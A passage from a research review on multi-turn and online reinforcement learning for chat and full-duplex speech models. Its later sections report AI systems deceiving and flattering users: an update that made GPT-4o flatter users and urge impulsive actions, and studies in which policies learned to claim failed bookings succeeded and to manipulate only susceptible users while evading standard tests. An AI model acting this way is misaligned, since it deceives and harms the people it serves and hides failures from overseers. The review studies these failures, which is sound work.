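The first row is also the closest available test of labelling later replies. Labelling every turn clearly helped, but this training was online, and no version was trained on early turns alone.

In another baseline, the researchers continued the conversation after both replies before asking for a verdict. With the smaller model and another AI judge, the policy trained on these verdicts won only 48.5% of comparisons with the ordinary single-turn one, so judging each reply by what followed made no measurable difference in this test. Multi-turn RLHF beat both baselines about 60% of the time. Lang and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date during training because they reflect how the earlier policy would have continued. They also point out that the pairs compare only replies to the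 same history, not different routes through the conversation.

MTPO can in principle address missing later turns, outdated histories and delayed consequences together, because the current policy writes all the model's turns and the judgement covers the whole conversation. But the preference model and the simulated student stay fixed, so either can become unreliable as the policy changes. The results also measure agreement with Gemini Ultra, which generated the dialogues, supplied the preferences and judged the final policies. Lang and colleagues say that this was the aim and that the experiment is a proof of concept.

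A simulated car sale, in which the policy had to get a high price, provided a more objective test of MTPO. MTPO scored 57.1 when trained only on which of two conversations had done better, compared with 58.4 for ordinary reinforcement learning trained on the price itself. Comparisons between whole conversations can therefore be nearly as useful for training as scores, at least when the comparisons are reliable.

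### Can people judge long conversations?

*Iterative Policy Optimization* argues that preferences between long conversations are often impractical to collect, but it doesn't measure the difficulty. If two conversations each have 20 turns, with 30 words from the user and 150 from the assistant per turn, they contain 7,200 words. At 240 words a minute, a rater needs half an hour of reading to produce one comparison. In half that time, the rater could read one conversation and mark all 20 replies.

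Those 20 marks would also show where the conversation went wrong, unlike a single verdict. But a rater who marked each reply before reading on would miss the value of the clarifying question. As a compromise, raters could read the whole conversation first and then mark the replies that helped or harmed it. This adds little reading, though hindsight could lead them to blame a sensible reply for an unlucky outcome.

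An automatic final score can be misleading too. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had people play the customers in τ-Bench. The benchmark's check compares the final database with the expected result. People rated 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check as successful, and 33% of those that passed it as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Known faults in the benchmark may explain some of the disagreement, but a policy trained on such a score could still learn to pass the check without satisfying the customer.

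### Rewarding consistency at every turn

For consistency, developers can reward each turn directly. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to play a student, a patient and a conversation partner. One common failure was a simulated patient with depression who became cheerful after a single exchange. The researchers generated complete dialogues and used PPO with a score for every reply from an AI judge. They defined three measures:

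- whether the reply fits the persona in the instructions;
- whether it contradicts any earlier reply by the same speaker;
- whether questions about the persona still get the same answers from the conversation as from the instructions.

This training reduced inconsistency by more than 55%. This is direct evidence that multi-turn training can make a model more consistent, although the trained model was the simulated user and the assistant stayed fixed. Models can also become more consistent without online training. In *Point of Order* (2025), fine-tuning reduced drift in long simulations of civic debate. The researchers measured how reliably a speaker could be identified from a speech, and the average change in this measure between early and late turns fell from 0.128 to 0.080. Fine-tuning helped in 12 of 18 comparisons.

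Measuring consistency requires more care for an assistant than for a simulated patient. If an assistant gives the wrong date at turn 3, it should correct the date at turn 4, even though this contradicts its earlier reply. A reward that penalises every contradiction would train it to defend the error, so the judge has to distinguish a justified correction from an unexplained change.

### How closely do simulated users match people?

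In the dinner example, a simulated user who is too patient can make the worse reply look better. The clarifying question scores 0.8 on average if the user answers it. But if some real users give up instead, and an abandoned conversation scores 0, the question does worse than the immediate suggestion once more than 37.5% of real users leave. A simulator that always answers would still rank the question higher.

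Zhou and colleagues compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, using the same assistant. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulated customers also gave more information at once and complained less about mistakes. Most general-purpose models made the tasks easier for the assistant than people did. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

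Other comparisons are more favourable or mixed. *SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people in evaluating assistants. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) finds both similarities and significant differences between people and simulated users in nearly identical conversations.

Another model's rating is not enough to show that a simulator behaves like a human user. In *ToolTurns* (2026), an AI judge gave simulated users 0.851 on average and the reference dialogues 0.772. *ToolTurns* attributes the simulators' higher score partly to longer conversations and partly to their cooperative, wordy style, and warns against concluding that they are more human.

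In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested user simulators by how well the assistants trained with them work with people, which is what matters most for training. They trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, changing only the simulated user. One simulator was a general model told to play a user, and the other was the same model fine-tuned on real users' messages from WildChat. In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator won 50.6% (±4.2 points) of comparisons with the untrained assistant, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% (±3.8 points).

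Better role-playing helped somewhat, but fine-tuning the simulator helped more. On WildBench, a benchmark built from real conversations, the win rate against the untrained assistant was 55.4% with the basic role-playing simulator, 59.9% when the first message came from a real user, and 61.3% when the simulator was given traits such as impatience. With the fine-tuned simulator, it was 68.4%. A larger role-playing model brought little improvement, but a larger fine-tuned one raised the win rate to 75.0%.

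This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' results, in which four models trained to imitate users or people scored no better than general ones. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the conflict. A τ-Bench customer has to remember a detailed role with names, order numbers and constraints, and Zhou and colleagues think their specialised models followed such instructions too poorly. Suh and colleagues' users had only a general aim in an open conversation. A simulator that works well for training in one setting may therefore fail in another.

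Suh and colleagues also found that they could detect a poor simulator before involving people by testing assistants with simulators they weren't trained with. Assistants trained with role-playing simulators did much worse when tested with the fine-tuned one, while the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also did well with the others. Their conversations had at most five exchanges, however, so they haven't shown whether a simulated user remains realistic for 20 turns or more.

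## What has online training done for real-time speech models?

Researchers have now trained Moshi and similar speech models online, on replies that the models generate during training. The trained models usually answer sooner and cut in on users' pauses less often. In 2025, Wu and colleagues hoped for a model that keeps improving as it has new conversations with its users. The newer studies instead use recordings of people talking to each other and score the model's replies automatically. None tests whether a speech model stays consistent through a long conversation.

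### Why speech is harder

A language model can judge a spoken reply from its transcript, but the transcript doesn't reveal a bored or impatient tone. Another program has to detect from the audio when the speech model was speaking.

Turns also overlap, and a half-second difference in timing can change the right behaviour. If a user planning a dinner says "One guest can't eat, um, nuts", the assistant should stay silent during the "um". A quick "mm-hm" while the user is talking, which linguists call a backchannel, is usually welcome, but a full answer at the same moment is an interruption. *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) classifies such moments by timing, from clean handovers to simultaneous speech and shared silence, and by intent, such as claiming the floor or hesitating. This gives a few dozen types of interaction that a system might face.

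Moshi runs at 12.5 steps a second, so a two-minute conversation involves 1,500 choices about whether to speak. A single score for the whole conversation gives little indication of which choices were good.

### Feedback on finished replies

Half a sentence is also hard to judge. Arora, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by judging only finished replies. Despite the title, they trained offline, using DPO on 165,700 preference pairs. The conversation histories came from Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls. A turn-based speech model, which waits for the user to finish, generated ten candidate replies at a time, and automatic judges compared them for meaning, sound quality, intelligibility or emotion.

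A full-duplex model generates its reply in short blocks while the user's audio keeps arriving. To train one on these pairs, the researchers added up the log-probabilities of the blocks:

ln π(reply) = Σ ln π(block b | everything heard and said before block b)

They then used the total in the DPO loss, so every block shared the verdict on the whole reply.

The full-duplex model's average rating from a language model barely rose, from 5.95 to 6.00. The turn-based model gained slightly more, from 6.18 to 6.33, but its training goals conflicted. Training on emotion alone improved its average rank for matching human speakers' emotions from 2.29 to 1.98, where lower is better, while training on all the goals together worsened it to 3.00. Arora and colleagues suggest that the judge of meaning encouraged safe, generic answers, which were less expressive. Their training did not reward timing.

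### When a timing reward damages the words

ORISE, a 2025 method, trained full-duplex models online to improve their timing. It used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm, with rewards from simple rules applied to the audio, so it needed no labelled data. Ohashi and colleagues report that it improved the balance between stopping for interruptions and talking through backchannels in noisy surroundings.

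In *ASPIRin*, Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that online training can make what a model says worse. They trained Moshi with GRPO on about 1,300 two-minute clips of conversation. The reward was the share of the model's utterances that overlapped the user's speech by no more than a second, multiplied by the share that began within a second of the user finishing. If eight out of ten utterances met the first condition and six met the second, the reward was 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

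With ordinary GRPO, Moshi became faster but also more intrusive and less coherent. In one example, a user suggested talking about exercise routines, and the model rambled about a friend's dog, repeating "you know". When a reply is well timed, ordinary GRPO makes the words in that reply more likely, even though other words would have earned the same reward.

ASPIRin, the researchers' alternative, trains only the choice between speaking and staying silent. It adds up the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of all the word tokens, and separately those of the padding tokens that represent silence:

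P(speak) = e^(sum of word logits) / (e^(sum of word logits) + e^(sum of padding logits))

Raising P(speak) raises every word's logit by the same amount. Adding 0.5 to the logits of both "sure" and "dog", for example, doesn't change the odds between them. What the model says can still shift somewhat, because the same parameters produce all the logits.

| Measure | Moshi | Ordinary GRPO | ASPIRin |
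|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause in recorded conversation (lower is better) | 49.5% | 70.4% | 48.6% |
| Takes its turn when the user has finished | 74.8% | 85.7% | 76.5% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.16 s | 0.61 s | 0.99 s |
| Content score after an interruption | 3.89 | 3.25 | 3.73 |

ASPIRin largely protected the content, and it repeated far fewer word pairs than ordinary GRPO (5.4% against 11.7%). The paper gives no such figure for the original Moshi, so training may still have added some repetition. The gains in timing were small, and on a second set of pauses, made with synthetic speech, ASPIRin took over slightly more often than Moshi had. Each group contained only two samples, and normalizing two scores gives +1 and −1 however close they are, so a trivial difference in timing counted as much as a large one.

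### Moshi's developers try online training

Ohashi's team includes researchers from Kyutai, the Paris laboratory that developed Moshi. Two team members also worked on the 2025 preference study. They took short segments from recorded conversations to cover four situations: a pause, the end of a turn, an opportunity for a backchannel and an interruption. Moshi generated several continuations for each segment, and GRPO trained it to favour the better ones.

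The timing rewards followed simple rules, such as staying silent during a pause. At the ends of turns and after interruptions, a large language model also scored the reply from a transcript for relevance and naturalness. The researchers normalized the timing and content scores separately before adding them, so that neither could dominate just because it varied more.

They trained one version on Fisher, a collection of telephone calls between randomly paired people, and another on Seamless Interaction, which includes improvised scenes by actors and natural conversations. The last four rows of the table come from live conversations in which GPT-Realtime, a commercial voice model, played the user.

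| Measure | Moshi | Trained on Fisher | Trained on Seamless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes over during a pause in recorded conversation (lower is better) | 52.8% | 41.7% | 46.3% |
| Takes its turn when the user has finished | 73.9% | 96.6% | 95.8% |
| Delay after an interruption | 1.38 s | 0.46 s | 0.41 s |
| Content score after an interruption | 3.44 | 3.58 | 3.63 |
| Following instructions, everyday conversation | 2.22 | 2.50 | 2.62 |
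| Handling corrections | 2.34 | 2.82 | 3.30 |
| Keeping track of details | 2.44 | 2.64 | 2.74 |
| Safety | 2.72 | 2.82 | 3.44 |

The first two rows are most informative together, because developers can easily improve one at the expense of the other. In *AdaptDuplex*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) made a different speech model respond better to interruptions just by adding a constant to its logit for speaking, but it then handled backchannels and background speech worse. Moshi improved at both waiting and responding, which suggests that it learned to tell a pause from the end of a turn.

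Further runs with the Fisher data support the warning from ASPIRin. Without the content judge, the content score after interruptions dropped from 3.58 to 3.05, below that of the original Moshi. Removing the recorded conversation before each segment lowered the score for following instructions from 2.50 to 2.21, which left no gain from training.

The choice of recordings can affect behaviour that the timing rewards don't measure. The researchers also trained PersonaPlex, a version of Moshi with adjustable voices and roles. Its safety score fell from 3.26 to 3.00 after training on Fisher but was 3.28 after training on Seamless. They suspect that the friendly, cooperative style of Fisher's telephone calls made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

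These results show that online training can improve Moshi in conversations with several turns, but not that it works better than the offline training of 2025, because Ohashi and colleagues did not include Moshi-Aligned in the comparison or ask people to rate the conversations.

### DuplexPO: practising the moments that matter

*Decoupling Conversational Dynamics in Full-Duplex Spoken Models through Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduced DuplexPO. DuplexPO starts with a speech model that can already follow instructions and trains its timing only in short windows of recorded conversation from Fisher and Seamless.

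One of the two people in a recording stands in for the assistant. A window opens one second before that person speaks and closes two seconds after they stop, or earlier if the next window is about to begin. If the person says a backchannel such as "mm-hm" from 40.0 to 40.4 seconds, the window runs from 39.0 to 42.4 seconds. The model makes a decision every 0.08 seconds, so this window contains about 42 decisions, while a 210-second recording, the longest used in training, contains 2,625. Training uses at most three windows with full turns and one with a backchannel from each conversation.

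Until the window opens, the model receives the recorded speech of both people. Inside the window, it generates its own behaviour four times. DuplexPO therefore uses online replies with offline histories, like the LT-MIXED condition in the REFUEL experiment. The user's speech inside the window is also recorded, so it continues even if the model comes in too early, when a real user might stop talking.

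The reward combines several scores:

- **Starting a turn.** The score is e^(−τ²/(2σ²)), where τ is the difference in seconds between the model's start and the person's. The tolerance σ is smaller for early starts than for late ones.
- **Backchannels.** The model scores 1 if it speaks during the person's backchannel, and less the further away it is.
- **Stopping.** After the user interrupts, the score falls from 0 towards −1 if the model keeps talking beyond a short allowance.
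- **Other faults.** The model loses points for missing a turn, for example, or for letting a backchannel grow into a speech.

Suppose σ is 0.5 seconds for late starts and 0.25 seconds for early ones (invented values). Starting half a second late then scores 0.61 and starting half a second early scores 0.14, regardless of the words spoken.

GRPO then weights each of the four samples by comparing its reward with the group's average. The researchers also tried a DPO-style variant, which uses only the best and worst samples as a preference pair.

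They compared both with two supervised models. One had no training on Fisher or Seamless, and the other learned to imitate the natural conversations in them.

| Test | Supervised baseline | Supervised, with natural conversations | DPO-style variant | DuplexPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher: average error in starting time | 0.98 s | 1.14 s | 0.81 s | 0.69 s |
| Fisher: stops in time after a full turn | 92.1% | 78.9% | 93.6% | 98.7% |
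| Fisher: stops in time after a backchannel | 57.1% | 57.1% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Seamless: average error in starting time | 1.22 s | 1.34 s | 1.00 s | 1.03 s |
| Seamless: stops in time after a full turn | 78.5% | 63.0% | 77.8% | 93.6% |
| Seamless: stops in time after a backchannel | 79.4% | 63.4% | 84.7% | 93.3% |

DuplexPO's clearest advantage was in stopping. Its perfect score after backchannels on Fisher may be less impressive than it looks, because the figures in that row probably come from few events. Two of them, 57.1% and 71.4%, match four and five out of seven.

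Supervised training to imitate people made the model's timing worse on nearly every measure, while reinforcement learning on the same kind of recordings improved it. This favours reinforcement learning, but it doesn't isolate the effect of learning from newly sampled replies, because the two methods also have different training goals. Comparing DuplexPO with the DPO-style variant doesn't isolate that effect either, because both learned from newly sampled behaviour, using the same windows and reward. That comparison tests how to use the samples.

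On a separate test with hesitant speakers, DuplexPO cut the delay before answering from 7.33 to 0.24 seconds. Commercial systems took 1.6 to 3.8 seconds, so the baseline was unusually slow. The trained model also started 5% of its utterances while the user was speaking, down from 8% before training.

The training preserved the content of the model's replies. Scores rose slightly on all eight tests of knowledge, instruction following, speech understanding and reasoning, including from 72.0% to 75.3% on Llama Questions. ASPIRin's problem with ordinary word tokens is therefore avoidable. Restricting the updates to short windows and penalising movement away from the earlier policy probably both helped.

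Li and colleagues write that users find the trained model more natural, but the evidence comes from an AI judge. Gemini 3.0 Pro, instructed to ignore answer quality, chose DuplexPO over the baseline in 20 of 26 Fisher conversations and 264 of 383 Seamless conversations. To check the judge, the researchers moved all the assistant's speech one second earlier or later. The judge chose the original timing over the early version in 21 of 26 cases and over the late version in 18 of 26, though the second result could be chance.

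The researchers also replaced their hand-written reward with one based on a neural network that predicts the state of a conversation. On Seamless, the resulting model stopped in time after only 67.6% of full turns, compared with 93.6% with the hand-written reward. But simple rules also have a weakness. Chen, Ji and colleagues argue in *Dual-Axis Generative Reward Model Toward Semantic and Turn-taking Robustness* that current automatic measures of interaction rely on superficial stand-ins for quality, such as behavioural statistics. For example, a model could start speaking at nearly the same times as a person and still be a poor listener.

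### How much does supervised training contribute?

These systems went through a large amount of supervised training before reinforcement learning. Before DuplexPO, the model had learned from 70,000 hours of spoken questions and conversations. AdaptDuplex, which extends the general-purpose model Qwen3-Omni, went through several supervised stages that began with ordinary turn-taking and later added interruptions and overlaps. Its main training set contained 765,424 synthetic dialogues.

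GRPO was the last stage of AdaptDuplex's training, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as a "preliminary increment". AdaptDuplex scored 69.6 on a test with human recordings, ahead of two other full-duplex models, which scored 60.6 and 48.7. The three systems differ in training data and design, so we can't tell from these scores how much GRPO added.

### Split-second decisions and consistency over minutes

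Li and colleagues object to ORISE's practice of rewarding whole sequences, because one score makes it hard to tell which decisions caused success or failure. This is a strong argument when it comes to timing. Suppose a model times nine replies well and one badly. A single score pushes the probability of all ten in the same direction, and it takes many more samples to separate the bad one from the rest. Scoring short windows separately would give the bad reply its own score.

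A short window can still come after a long stretch of conversation. If a user often pauses mid-sentence, the other person in the recording may have learned to wait, and a window late in the conversation could teach the model to do the same. But the window doesn't capture how a reply affects the rest of the conversation, so a well-timed answer in the first minute scores just as well even if the model contradicts it in the fourth. Li and colleagues acknowledge that DuplexPO may miss long-range effects and suggest adding objectives that cover more of the dialogue.

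Developers could score timing in short windows and content over the whole conversation. Ohashi and colleagues already score the two separately within a segment, but none of these studies scores content over a whole conversation. That would require histories that include the model's own earlier turns, because developers can't tell from a recording of two people whether the model contradicts itself.

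| Study | Earlier turns | Compared replies | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Two people on the telephone | A turn-based model, before training | Language model and automatic audio measures |
| Hsiao and colleagues | Recorded user, with the model's own earlier utterances | The current policy | Timing rules |
| Ohashi and colleagues | Recorded human conversation | The current policy | Timing rules and a language model |
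| Li and colleagues | Recorded human conversation | The current policy | Timing rules |

ASPIRin comes closest to training a model on its own conversations, since one sample can contain several of the model's utterances. But the user's side is a recording, so it doesn't change in response to those utterances, and the reward doesn't depend on their content.

### How long are the tests?

Most tests of full-duplex models examine one event at a time. In *DuplexAct*, Dong, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 4,691 examples averaging about ten seconds (12.44 hours in total). They checked whether a model acted at the right moment and, if so, whether what it did next made sense.

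Many models managed the timing of their responses but not the content. Moshi took the floor in 67.5% of the cases where it should have interrupted, but it never then said what the situation required. When a user's brief reaction called for a shorter answer, the models correctly kept talking 85.4% of the time on average, but they adapted the answer properly in only 4.5% of those cases. Rewards for timing alone would not penalise either failure. The 14 models tested did not include DuplexPO or Ohashi and colleagues' versions of Moshi.

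The live conversations with GPT-Realtime go further, because a model has to accept corrections and remember details from earlier turns. They still have a time limit, and the scores don't separate early turns from late ones. DuplexPO's tests cover windows throughout each recorded conversation, but the published results combine them, so they don't show whether timing gets worse towards the end. Even a breakdown by position would mainly measure timing, not whether the model keeps to what it said earlier.

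People didn't rate the conversations in any of these newer studies either. The longest conversations in this group with human ratings are still the two-minute ones with Moshi-Aligned, which was trained offline.

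## What happens when the feedback comes from live users?

Developers can log users' reactions for months and then train on them offline, so feedback from users doesn't require online training. Bringing in live users changes who judges the replies and usually also supplies conversation histories from a recent version of the model.

User feedback is attractive for long conversations because it comes from people who have a real goal and have followed everything said so far. But in April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users, and according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on users' ratings had probably contributed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues also found in simulations that models can learn to manipulate only the few users who reward manipulation (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing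 LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

### What users say at later turns

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a dataset of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% were opening requests, and 40% asked for something new. In another 26.5%, users tried the same request again and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

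In 83% of user messages after the fifth turn, the user tried again and gave feedback. Logs like these therefore contain many objections from late in a conversation, which are missing from data that covers only the first problematic reply.

Satisfied users have mostly left by then, so the figure doesn't mean that 83% of all users are unhappy. Suppose 100 people start a conversation and 80 get what they want within five turns. If 17 of the remaining 20 keep correcting the model, 85% of late messages are corrections, although only 17 of the original 100 are still having trouble. Long conversations are also fairly rare in WildChat, where the average is 2.54 turns, so developers need a large archive to learn much about turn 20.

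### From complaints to preference pairs

Jin and colleagues turned the renewed attempts into training data in four steps:

1. A language model finds a message in which the user asks again with feedback.
2. The policy rewrites its previous reply in light of that message.
3. A reward model discards the rewrite if it scores below the original, and a further filter removes poor-quality pairs.
4. DPO trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original.

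If the assistant suggests an almond cake and the user replies that one guest can't eat nuts, the rewrite might suggest the lemon tart instead. The history in the pair ends before the user's reply, so the policy learns to avoid the mistake but doesn't learn how to respond when a user points it out.

The researchers also had a model write a short description of each user from their past conversations, noting, for example, that the user likes statistics. They added this description, p, to the DPO loss, replacing π(y|x) with π(y|x,p). Whether a reply counts as good can then depend on the user.

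For the many requests that never received a complaint, the policy wrote 64 replies per prompt. A reward model scored the replies given the user's description, and the best and worst became a preference pair. This is online DPO with offline user data, because the policy writes new replies during training but no user sees them.

The next table shows how often OpenAI's o3 chose each trained model's replies over ChatGPT's original ones in held-out conversations from 100 users. The trained models are all versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

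| Training | Suits this user | Follows instructions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the complaint | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% |
| General reward model | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
| Reward model that knows the user's history | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% |

Rewrites guided by users' complaints raised the overall win rate by 19.5 points, and rewrites made without the complaints raised it by 13.8, so the complaints account for less than a third of the gain. Using each user's history added 3.4 points to the result from a general reward model, mostly by making replies suit that user better.

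The filter, which used a reward model to select which user complaints to learn from, mattered more than either. Without it, training on the guided rewrites raised the overall win rate by only 2.5 points. Data from 1,268 users also worked better than the same amount from ten.

Ten people also compared replies and preferred the two trained models to the original Llama about 73% of the time, though they were judging other people's conversations. The scores aren't separated by turn, so they don't show whether replies late in a conversation improved.

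The training data has another mismatch, between the users' messages and the assistant turns. To avoid training on ChatGPT's text, the researchers kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new assistant turns around them. Some complaints may therefore be about mistakes that ChatGPT made but Llama did not.

The users' messages also stayed fixed. Jin and colleagues expect "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own users, but they didn't test one. *Position* (2026) makes the same case for deployed agents in general, arguing that developers waste useful feedback if people have to decide when and how to update the policy.

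### Users who are polite about failure

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated a faster feedback loop, in which small models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters served simulated users by day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. In a simulated online shop, the smaller model initially scored 13 out of 100. When the judge knew the true outcome of each purchase, the model's score rose to 62 within a week and stayed there.

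In other runs, the judge was a separate model that saw only the request and the user's reaction. One version counted politeness as approval. When the shopping model failed to buy a pair of loafers, the simulated user thanked it warmly for trying and left, and the judge gave the attempt full marks. In three of the five runs with this judge, scores fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

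Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the user's reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It classified 1.0% of the reactions in which users gave up or complained politely as success, compared with 15.8% for the earlier version. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, but by day 60 those four had fallen to between 9 and 22, even though at least 90% of their lessons were correct. The cause is unclear. The small number of lessons, about two a day, may not explain the drop, because runs in an earlier experiment held their gains for two weeks with fewer.

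Even a judge that interprets users' reactions well can't learn from them what the users don't know. In simulated customer service, the customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether a task was complete. They often thanked the assistant sincerely after it had failed, and 80% of the conversations the judge accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the larger model's success rate fell from 23% to 4%. It also fell to 13% when the judge knew the true outcomes, so bad feedback explains at most part of the loss. With three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

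These were very small models, and in the shop they mainly learned to complete a purchase at all. A larger model might be less affected by a few wrong lessons. But whatever the model's size, a user's thanks may not match the actual result.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it three days later. By OpenAI's account, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

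OpenAI trains its chat models with a mixture of reward signals. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, alongside changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the shift towards flattery, because people sometimes favour agreeable replies.

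An invented example shows how this can happen without any fault in the main reward. Suppose the main reward is 0.8 for a frank reply and 0.6 for a flattering one, while the predicted user rating is 0.5 for the frank reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the rating counts for a quarter as much as the main reward, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.925 to 0.825. If both count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.3. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever the rating counts for more than half as much as the main reward.

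OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It hasn't published the weights or the results of training without the new reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the change came from the thumbs data.

GPT-4o had received five major updates in about a year, and continuous updating was not the problem. This update went through offline tests, expert checks and a trial with a small number of users. The offline tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. Users' approval counted both in training and in the decision to release, so a fault that users liked could get through both stages.

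*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the model's sycophancy, attributes it to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. A user can press thumbs-up seconds after reading a reply that encourages them to quit their job, but the consequences may take months to appear, and the rating will not reflect them.

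### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams and colleagues studied the same weakness with simulated users in four situations:

- a user in a therapy-style chat wants encouragement for a harmful habit;
- a user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error;
- a user asks whether to try something risky for the first time;
- a user asks about a political issue and wants agreement.

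The starting model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which almost always behaved well. In each round, the current policy talked with the simulated users, and another model produced the users' ratings. KTO, a method that learns from good and bad examples, then trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-rated conversations. This is batch-online training, as the term is used here.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, users couldn't see the error message and gave bad ratings when the model mentioned it. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to cast doubt on the trip so that the user would drop it. Larger Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

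In the therapy-style chats, the researchers then had only some users reward bad advice. Background notes suggested that these susceptible users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to do so when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

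A hypothetical example shows how a model can raise its average rating by targeting susceptible users. Suppose these users rate honest advice 0.4 and encouragement 0.9, while everyone else rates them 0.8 and 0.2. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average rating is 0.792 when everyone gets honest advice and 0.214 when everyone gets encouragement. It is 0.802 when only the susceptible users get encouragement and the rest get honest advice. The gain of 0.01 over honest advice for everyone would hardly show in a company's overall statistics, but ratings from susceptible users rise by 0.5, which gives training a strong signal.

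Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the policy's scores were no different from the original model's.

The experiment shows that this kind of targeting can emerge, but not how common it would be with real people. The researchers designed the feedback themselves, and they acknowledge that the set-up for risky advice is unrealistic. Conversations in the main experiments had only one or two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became too unstable to make the behaviour noticeably worse. The risk in long conversations is therefore an extrapolation, but a reasonable one, because a longer chat gives a model more clues about the user.

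Paid annotators are harder to target because the model usually has no information about them. Williams and colleagues mention an exception, Anthropic's 2022 work on helpful and harmless assistants, in which annotators talked to the model themselves and could reveal some of their preferences.

### Three rewards for one robot

In *What you reward is what you learn*, Song, Okafuji and colleagues (2026) tested online learning on a robot that gave directions and chatted with visitors in a Japanese shopping mall for 12 days. The robot updated its behaviour after every encounter, but only its speaking speed (slow, normal or fast) and level of detail (concise or detailed) could change. The language model that generated its replies stayed the same.

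An algorithm called Thompson sampling chose the style. It counts each style's successes and failures, draws a plausible success rate for each from a probability distribution based on those counts, and uses the style with the highest draw. If the counts start at one success and one failure, a style that then succeeds 12 times and fails 8 times has an average draw of 13/22, or 0.59. Styles with few trials have more variable draws, so the algorithm still picks them occasionally.

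The researchers ran the algorithm separately with three definitions of success: a visitor rating of at least 6 out of 7, a conversation that ended with thanks or a goodbye, and a conversation with at least two exchanges. Three researchers watched by video and voted on the last two measures after each encounter. The table gives the success rate for each style, with the number of encounters in brackets.

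| Style | High rating | Thanks or goodbye | Two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, concise | 40.9% (44) | 33.3% (96) | 59.6% (198) |
| Slow, detailed | 48.7% (39) | 0% (9) | 25.0% (8) |
| Normal, concise | 63.3% (98) | 39.2% (148) | 55.6% (99) |
| Normal, detailed | 60.8% (240) | 36.2% (105) | 50.0% (18) |
| Fast, concise | 37.5% (16) | 38.6% (114) | 44.4% (27) |
| Fast, detailed | 55.8% (43) | 0% (8) | 59.8% (117) |

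Speech at normal speed did best for ratings, while fast, detailed speech did about as well as any style at keeping people for two exchanges. But none of the eight conversations in that fast, detailed style under the second reward ended with thanks or a goodbye.

A further run casts some doubt on that contrast. The robot chose styles at random, and fast, detailed speech led to a proper ending in 35 of 74 encounters. A fast style also did best by all three definitions of success. This run took place mainly on holidays, when the visitors were different, so it isn't a fair check of the algorithm. But it suggests that the mix of visitors, or the small number of trials, produced some of the differences in the table. The trial shows that live learning from the public is feasible, but it is weaker evidence about which style each reward favours.

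### Why "keep them talking" is a poor goal

Two exchanges with a mall robot may mean only that the visitor didn't walk away. In a long conversation, more turns can just as easily mean that the model keeps failing. An assistant that suggests the lemon tart straight away might finish in one exchange, while one that first suggests an almond cake and then a walnut tart takes three. A reward of one point per exchange would give the worse assistant three times as much.

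WildChat suggests a real problem with rewarding a model for long conversations. If most user messages after the fifth turn are renewed attempts at a request, the reward would often reinforce the model's failure to meet the request sooner.

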